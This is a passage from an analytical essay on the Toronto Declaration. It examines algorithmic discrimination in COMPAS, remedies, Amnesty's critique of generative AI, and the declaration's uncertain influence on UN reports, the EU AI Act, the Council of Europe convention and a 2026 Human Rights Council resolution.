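The developer could equalise the false positive rates by flagging 12 more people in group B who would not reoffend. The tool would then flag 32 people in that group, of whom only 16 would reoffend. Flagged people would have an 80% chance of reoffending in group A and a 50% chance in group B. Northpointe said it had avoided this unfairness. The developer could instead flag fewer people in group A, but the tool would then usually miss more of that group's reoffenders.

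The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *V* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *M* the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. Then:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*) / *V* × (1 − *M*)

If *V* and *M* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates have to differ too. The exceptions, such as a tool whose flags are never wrong, are of little practical use.

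*p* itself may also be unreliable, because ProPublica counted arrests, which are not the same as crimes. Statistics alone can't settle whether police in Broward County were quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, but if they were, the true difference between the groups would be smaller than 51% to 39%.

Paragraph 47(a) of the Toronto Declaration requires developers to correct for discrimination but does not specify which measure to equalise. Northpointe could have argued that its COMPAS scores already complied because they had a similar meaning for each race. ProPublica's figures would support the opposite conclusion. The drafters knew of this dispute, or at least of the article that started it, but offered no way to resolve it.

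The best reply is that discrimination law has never depended on a single statistic. Paragraph 45 says the actions required "will depend on the context", and the UN Human Rights Committee accepts differences in treatment that are justified. A lawyer would therefore start with how the score affects people. If a judge uses it to decide who stays in jail before trial, a false positive can keep an innocent person there, so the gap between false positive rates of 45% and 23% needs a very good justification. That would be hard to find for a tool that, by ProPublica's count, was right about 61% of the people it marked as likely to reoffend. If a charity used the same score to offer drug treatment, a false negative would be the more serious error, because someone would miss out on help.

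This reply is convincing as an account of the law, but it does not help developers much. They have to choose a measure before launch, and a court may rule years later that they chose wrongly. Some corrections also carry a legal risk. Using a different cut-off for each race could equalise the error rates, but two people with the same score would then be treated differently because of their race. The declaration's definition of discrimination includes a "preference", so a company would have to justify the correction too. The declaration would have been more useful if it had at least asked developers to publish which measure they chose and why.

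### The right to an effective remedy

Paragraph 52 of the Toronto Declaration requires that victims have access to prompt and effective remedies and that those responsible for the harm be held accountable. The Declaration divides these duties between companies and states.

Companies should tell people when a system has discriminated against them and explain how to challenge the result (paragraph 51c). They should set up clear, independent complaints processes and name the people responsible for resolving problems on time. Those people's decisions should be open to appeal and judicial review (53). A route to redress should exist before a system is deployed (17).

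States should make clear who is legally responsible for a decision that involves machine learning (56c). This matters because an employer can blame the software developer, who can blame the employer's data. Under paragraph 56(d), states should also provide reparation, which can involve three things:

- compensation for the victim
- sanctions against those responsible
- guarantees of non-repetition, which in the hiring case might mean withdrawing the software or changing it under supervision

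The drafters concede that existing laws may not be enough for this and that states may need new ones.

All of these remedies depend on somebody bringing a claim, which opacity can prevent. A person has to know that a system played a part in the decision, what score it gave them, and what went into that score. According to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, Northpointe disclosed some basics, such as the use of education and employment status among 137 questions, but said its calculations were proprietary. Defendants could rarely find out the basis of their own scores.

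Even a full explanation of one score would not prove indirect discrimination, because the claimant also has to show how the system treats other people. To show this, ProPublica needed a public records request, about 80,000 downloaded criminal records and considerable statistical work. It chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. A rejected job applicant has no such access to a private employer's files and would probably never suspect discrimination.

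Paragraph 54 recognises much of this problem, including the possibility that a company can't explain its own system. Its solution is mostly the documentation and disclosure described earlier, so the remedy is weakest against companies that have disclosed nothing. The declaration could have asked states to shift the burden of proof, so that a company would have to justify its system once a claimant had shown some sign of discrimination. EU equality law already works roughly this way.

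The Toronto Declaration asks states to "act cautiously" when using machine learning in courts (56b), because judges are supposed to provide remedies. This is surprisingly mild compared with paragraph 32(c), which rules out black-box systems in high-risk contexts. On a strict reading of that rule, a court should not use a secret formula to help decide who stays in jail. A supporter of COMPAS, one such formula, could answer that outsiders have tested its results, but that would do little to help a defendant contest an individual score.

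### Amnesty's case against generative AI

Amnesty has since applied human rights law to systems that hardly anyone had in mind in 2018. On 28 May 2026 it published *Unlawful by design* (2026), a briefing on generative AI. The briefing covers "standalone" products such as chatbots and image generators, but not generative features inside other software, such as a word processor. Amnesty looked at the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DeepSeek, among others.

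The main argument is about privacy. Developers train these models on huge quantities of text and images scraped from the web, including personal data, usually without people's knowledge. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. As Amnesty International interprets the law, an interference must have a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, and must be necessary and proportionate. Amnesty argues that indiscriminate scraping cannot be proportionate, so it wants states to prohibit standalone systems built on scraping that lacks safeguards against collecting personal data without consent.

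Amnesty also argues that the models discriminate, because they reproduce the biases in their training data. Researchers in Australia, where 64% of pharmacists are women, asked OpenAI's image generator DALL-E for pictures of pharmacists. Women made up 29.7% of the people it depicted, and none had dark skin. A 2024 UNESCO study found that one language model described women in domestic roles four times as often as men. Amnesty calls on companies to eliminate such biases or, where they can't, withdraw the models from commercial and public use. This goes further than paragraph 48, which only keeps a system out of a particular context.

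The argument about discrimination seems the weaker of the two. Stereotyped pictures can do harm, but it is harder to show that they impair a particular person's rights than it was with the Dutch benefits model, which led officials to stop families' payments. The argument would be stronger if an employer used a chatbot to screen applicants. Much of the evidence also concerns older models. Amnesty acknowledges that information on GPT-5's training data is unavailable, and infers from earlier practice that OpenAI probably still relies on scraped data.

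The privacy argument has a more direct legal difficulty, because regulators may not accept that web scraping is unlawful in general. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) summarises draft guidelines on scraping from European data protection authorities. According to the draft, developers often rely on their "legitimate interests" as a lawful basis. They have to identify a clear interest, show that scraping is necessary and weigh it against people's rights and expectations. Some scraping could pass this test, though Amnesty would presumably reply that collection on this scale can't. In *Global* (2026), the press release for the briefing, Likhita Banerji of Amnesty says the companies' design choices "are not inevitable", and the briefing points to smaller language models as an alternative.

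Amnesty wrote to ten companies before publication. Google, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Stability AI and VMware had not replied when the briefing came out. Five did:

- OpenAI said it limits personal information in training, for example by excluding sources that aggregate large amounts of it, and trains its models not to answer requests for private information about individuals. Amnesty did not verify this.
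- Meta said it was committed to the UN Guiding Principles but did not have time to respond to the analysis in detail.
- Microsoft, which Amnesty had asked about environmental harm, said an independent firm had assessed the human rights impact of its generative AI products in 2024 and 2025.
- Intel, which Amnesty had asked about discrimination, cited its human rights policies and said it may not control all end uses of its products.
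- Amazon said it had assessed its cloud computing business in 2025 and drawn up plans to address the risks.

As Amnesty summarises them, none of the replies addresses the evidence about biased outputs. Meta, Intel and Amazon all cite the UN Guiding Principles, so they at least accept the standard that the Toronto Declaration uses. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether they meet it. To Amnesty's knowledge, for example, Amazon has not published the plans that came out of its assessment.

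## What can be shown about its influence

When Meta, Intel and Amazon answered Amnesty in 2026, all three cited the UN Guiding Principles. This does not show that the Toronto Declaration influenced them, because the Principles are seven years older and any company can read them directly. Most claims about the declaration's influence run into the same difficulty. There are four kinds of evidence, and they are not equally strong:

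- A later author cites the declaration, which proves that the author knew of it.
- A later text repeats its wording. This counts only if the wording is distinctive, since phrases like "effective remedy" come from the treaties.
- People who worked on the declaration also worked on the later text. They may have brought its ideas with them, but they might have argued for the same things anyway.
- A later text makes similar demands. By itself this shows very little.

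### A footnote in a UN report

The best evidence is a UN report from August 2018, three months after the launch. In *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression*, David Kaye (2018) examined how AI affects what people can read and say online. He was the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, an independent expert who reports to the General Assembly and the Human Rights Council. In paragraph 51, he wrote that organisations using AI should disclose its limits, including "confidence measures, known failure scenarios and appropriate limitations on use". The footnote cites the Toronto Declaration, which has almost the same wording.

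Under this recommendation, a social network that uses AI to remove hate speech would publish how confident the system usually is, disclose errors it often makes, such as misclassifying sarcasm, and warn against relying on it without human review.

Kaye also made the demand stronger. In the declaration, a state's investigation of its systems "may include" disclosing known limitations, but he wrote in his report that both public bodies and companies "should" disclose them.

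The footnote refers to "art. 27 (d)", which is correct for the launch text, but the passage is paragraph 31(d) in the final text.

This is one footnote out of 58. Elsewhere the report overlaps with the declaration much more, but Kaye credits other people:

| Recommendation | Source cited |
|---|---|
| Disclose a system's known limits | The Toronto Declaration |
| Assess a public system's effects before using it, with outside review | AI Now Institute |
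| Do not let a supplier's secrecy defeat a public body's accountability | AI Now Institute |
| Compensate for data that reflects past discrimination | An essay by the philosopher Iason Gabriel |
| Keep human rights central when writing ethics codes | Article 19 and Privacy International |

Without the footnotes, a reader could easily have attributed all five recommendations to the declaration. Some of the overlap comes from AI Now's work on impact assessments, which the drafters also drew on. The organisations were also close to each other. AI Now and Article 19 endorsed the declaration, and someone from Privacy International sat on its steering committee.

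The two texts differ on what to tell the public about training data. The declaration suggests that companies may need to publish samples of training data where there is a risk of discrimination. Kaye thought that explanations for ordinary users should focus on a system's purpose and impact rather than its source code or training data. He left the technical detail to auditors, and wanted companies to make all their AI code fully auditable and publish the audit results. He also dealt with trade secrets, which the declaration's drafters left largely unresolved. He suggested, among other things, that a company could let an independent expert examine its algorithm in confidence.

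### The drafters' own list

The *Supporting material* page on the Toronto Declaration's website lists nine later texts and projects, "many of which borrow from or mention" the declaration. The page does not identify which ones do, and several seem unlikely to.

*Datasheets for Datasets* is the clearest example of a similar idea that can't have come from the published declaration. It proposes that people who create datasets should document where the data came from and what it is suitable for, which resembles the declaration's demand that companies disclose the source of their training data. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors first circulated the proposal in March 2018, two months before the declaration's launch.

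The list also includes the UN Human Rights Office's B-Tech Project and the Council of Europe's work on algorithms. B-Tech applies the UN Guiding Principles to technology companies, so it would resemble the declaration even without its influence. Kaye cites a Council of Europe study of algorithms and human rights with a 2017 document number, which suggests that the Council's work too began before the drafting meeting in Toronto.

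Access Now's *Human Rights in the Age of AI*, from November 2018, is also on the list, but Access Now co-wrote the declaration. The paper shows that the organisation kept working on the subject, as Amnesty did when it cited the declaration in its report on the Dutch benefits scandal, though neither publication is evidence that the declaration persuaded anyone new.

Fanny Hidvégi, one of the declaration's five lead drafters, also served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, which published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. The guidelines recommend a fundamental rights impact assessment for systems that could harm those rights, and the introductory recitals of the EU's AI Act refer to the guidelines. Hidvégi's membership is therefore a possible route of influence from the declaration to the Act, but the group had 52 members and the EU already had its own charter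 of fundamental rights to draw on.

### The Harvard comparison

*Principled Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2020 by Jessica Fjeld and four colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compares 36 sets of AI principles, including the Toronto Declaration. They chose especially visible or influential documents from governments, companies, civil society and others, and recorded which principles appeared in each.

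All 36 documents in the sample address fairness and non-discrimination, so the presence of this principle doesn't help to show whether the declaration spread it. Some of the documents, such as the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, are older than the declaration. Concern about biased software was also already widespread, partly because of ProPublica's 2016 article on COMPAS.

About 64% of the documents mention human rights, but only five, including the declaration, use them as their overall framework. Only four (11%) provide for a remedy when an automated decision harms someone. Remedy was the drafters' most distinctive demand and their main practical reason for preferring human rights law to ethics, but at the start of 2020 it had not spread far among prominent documents.

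The study was not designed to measure influence. That would require checking whether documents written after May 2018 differ from earlier ones, and whether the later ones cite the declaration or reuse its phrases. Even then, a change might have another cause, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect nine days after the launch. The sample also favours famous documents, so it would miss a city council that copied the declaration's procurement rules without publicity.

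### Reception among researchers

The drafters hoped to reach people who build machine learning systems as well as lawyers, but there is better evidence that people in machine learning influenced the declaration than that it influenced them. The Toronto Declaration names the FAT/ML community of fairness researchers among the sources of its ideas, and Solon Barocas, a member of that community, sat on the steering committee.

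Four years after the launch, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Iason Gabriel published *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022). They argued that research on fair and accountable AI was not explicitly tied to any set of values, and that researchers often assumed a consensus that did not exist. They proposed human rights as a foundation because people across many cultures already recognise them. They also thought this would shift attention from the machine and its biases to the people it harms.

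This is close to what the drafters had argued in 2018. The paper seems more likely to show that their view had gained little acceptance than that it was spreading. Four prominent people in the field would hardly have needed to recommend human rights law if fairness researchers had already been using it routinely.

One reason may be that human rights law does not settle the choice between measures of fairness, which researchers often have to make.

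### The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

Many of the declaration's demands now appear in binding texts. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) explains how the UN Guiding Principles apply when governments and companies buy AI. The Working Group found that states are "increasingly shifting from voluntary guidelines to binding legislation", with the AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention as examples (quoted in Sanchez-Graells, *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*). But it also found "significant gaps" in how these rules cover procurement and deployment, including the lack of an approach based on human rights.

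The closest match to the Declaration in the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. Before using most high-risk systems, a public body must describe who is likely to be affected, which harms they face, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. It must then notify a regulator. The same duty applies to private providers of public services, and to companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

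A tax office that introduced a model like the Dutch childcare benefits one would have to carry out this assessment once the postponed rules apply in December 2027. It would not have to consult parents or give them the "decision-making power" that the declaration suggests. A private employer that bought software to rank job applicants would not have to do the assessment, although other rules for high-risk systems would apply.

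The Act also contains a requirement very similar to the sentence that Kaye borrowed. Under Article 13, the maker of a high-risk system must tell the organisations using it how accurate it is and which known circumstances could make it less accurate or put fundamental rights at risk. This information goes mainly to these organisations, not the public. The similarity probably doesn't come from the declaration, because the Act is largely modelled on product safety law, which has long required instructions of this kind.

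The European Commission's original proposal did not include the impact assessment, which the European Parliament added in 2023. Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Protect People's Rights* (2023) reports that 150 civil society organisations then urged negotiators to require such assessments and provide effective remedies. Human Rights Watch, one of the 150, had endorsed the Toronto Declaration at its launch. This suggests that the declaration's supporters had some part in the outcome, but it does not show that the declaration itself did.

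The Council of Europe's convention, adopted in May 2024, is closer to the declaration's approach because it is a human rights treaty. States that join must respect equality and non-discrimination throughout an AI system's life and take measures to overcome inequalities. The second requirement resembles the declaration's duty to promote equality actively.

| Demand in the declaration | EU AI Act (2024) | Council of Europe convention |
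|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before use | Compulsory for public bodies and some companies | States must ensure that risks to human rights are identified and reduced |
| Avoid black-box systems, and never use them in high-risk contexts | No such ban, but customers must be able to interpret a high-risk system's output | No such ban, but states must require adequate transparency and oversight |
| Stop using systems that discriminate | Bans on listed practices and correction of systems that break the rules | States must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban |
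| Provide an effective remedy | A right to complain to a regulator and, for some decisions, to an explanation | States must make accessible and effective remedies available |
| Regulate companies | Direct duties on companies | Each state chooses whether to apply the convention's duties to companies or take other measures |

The convention has stronger provisions on remedy than the Act, but weaker ones on companies. Neither has a general rule as strict as the declaration's, which requires states to "refrain altogether" from using discriminatory tools, though older equality law may still forbid such tools.

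Neither the Act nor the convention cites the declaration. This is only weak evidence against influence, because legislators and treaty negotiators normally cite laws and treaties and rarely cite statements by campaign groups. Access Now itself was cautious about claiming success. Its *UN Global Digital Compact* described the Act, the convention and other proposals as "seemingly grounded in the human rights framework", and warned that efforts to centre AI governance on human rights were under threat.

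### Resolution 63/15 and whether existing law is enough

On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 on AI and human rights without a vote. Yuval Shany, a professor of international law, writes in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law* that it is the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI, although the Council had passed others on new digital technologies since 2019. Thirteen states from four UN regions sponsored the resolution.

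By this account, the resolution overlaps considerably with the declaration. It reaffirms that international law applies to AI, from design to use. Its preamble lists non-discrimination among the rights at risk and supports human rights due diligence, impact assessments, transparency, human oversight and access to effective remedies. It also mentions harm to victims of racism.

However, the overlap consists only of similar demands. Shany, a fellow at the Institute for Ethics in AI, lists sources from the preamble that include the two main human rights covenants, the UN Guiding Principles, earlier Council resolutions and UNESCO's recommendations, but not the Toronto Declaration. The basic idea was also not new in 2018, since the Council had affirmed in 2012 that people's rights apply online as they do offline.

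The resolution is also softer than the declaration. It calls on states to take "appropriate measures" against AI's negative effects, and says that governance should take account of different national contexts and capacities. A poor country may reasonably need more time to set up a regulator, but a government could also use this wording to excuse weak protection.

In a joint statement published as ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), civil society groups welcomed the resolution's attention to economic and social rights and to the environment. But they thought it should have said more forcefully that AI increases harm to historically marginalised groups, which is the criticism closest to the declaration's subject. They also regretted that it did not deal adequately with AI surveillance or with the rights to assemble and form associations.

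Shany called the resolution a welcome development that "falls short in several ways". His more fundamental objections are to existing human rights law, which he argues in a white paper for the same institute has no AI-specific rules between broad principles and technical standards. He warns against relying too much on courts and expert bodies to stretch old treaties, and against overloading rights that states created for other purposes. He also thinks existing law can't fully capture features peculiar to AI, such as black-box systems.

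These objections matter for the declaration because it takes its definition of discrimination from an expert committee. Shany's point about detail seems right, and the dispute over COMPAS is a good example. Lottie Lane compared national, regional and international efforts in *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* and reached a compatible conclusion. She found that many make the law more certain, but that the law still badly needs further clarification, especially on what private developers must do.

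The drafters, who also wanted new laws, could argue that negotiating new rules is risky because states may agree to less than existing law already requires of them. The Council of Europe convention shows this risk in one respect, since it lets each state decide whether to apply the convention's duties directly to companies. A government that wanted to do little could cite the new treaty, and its critics would then have to rely on the older law.
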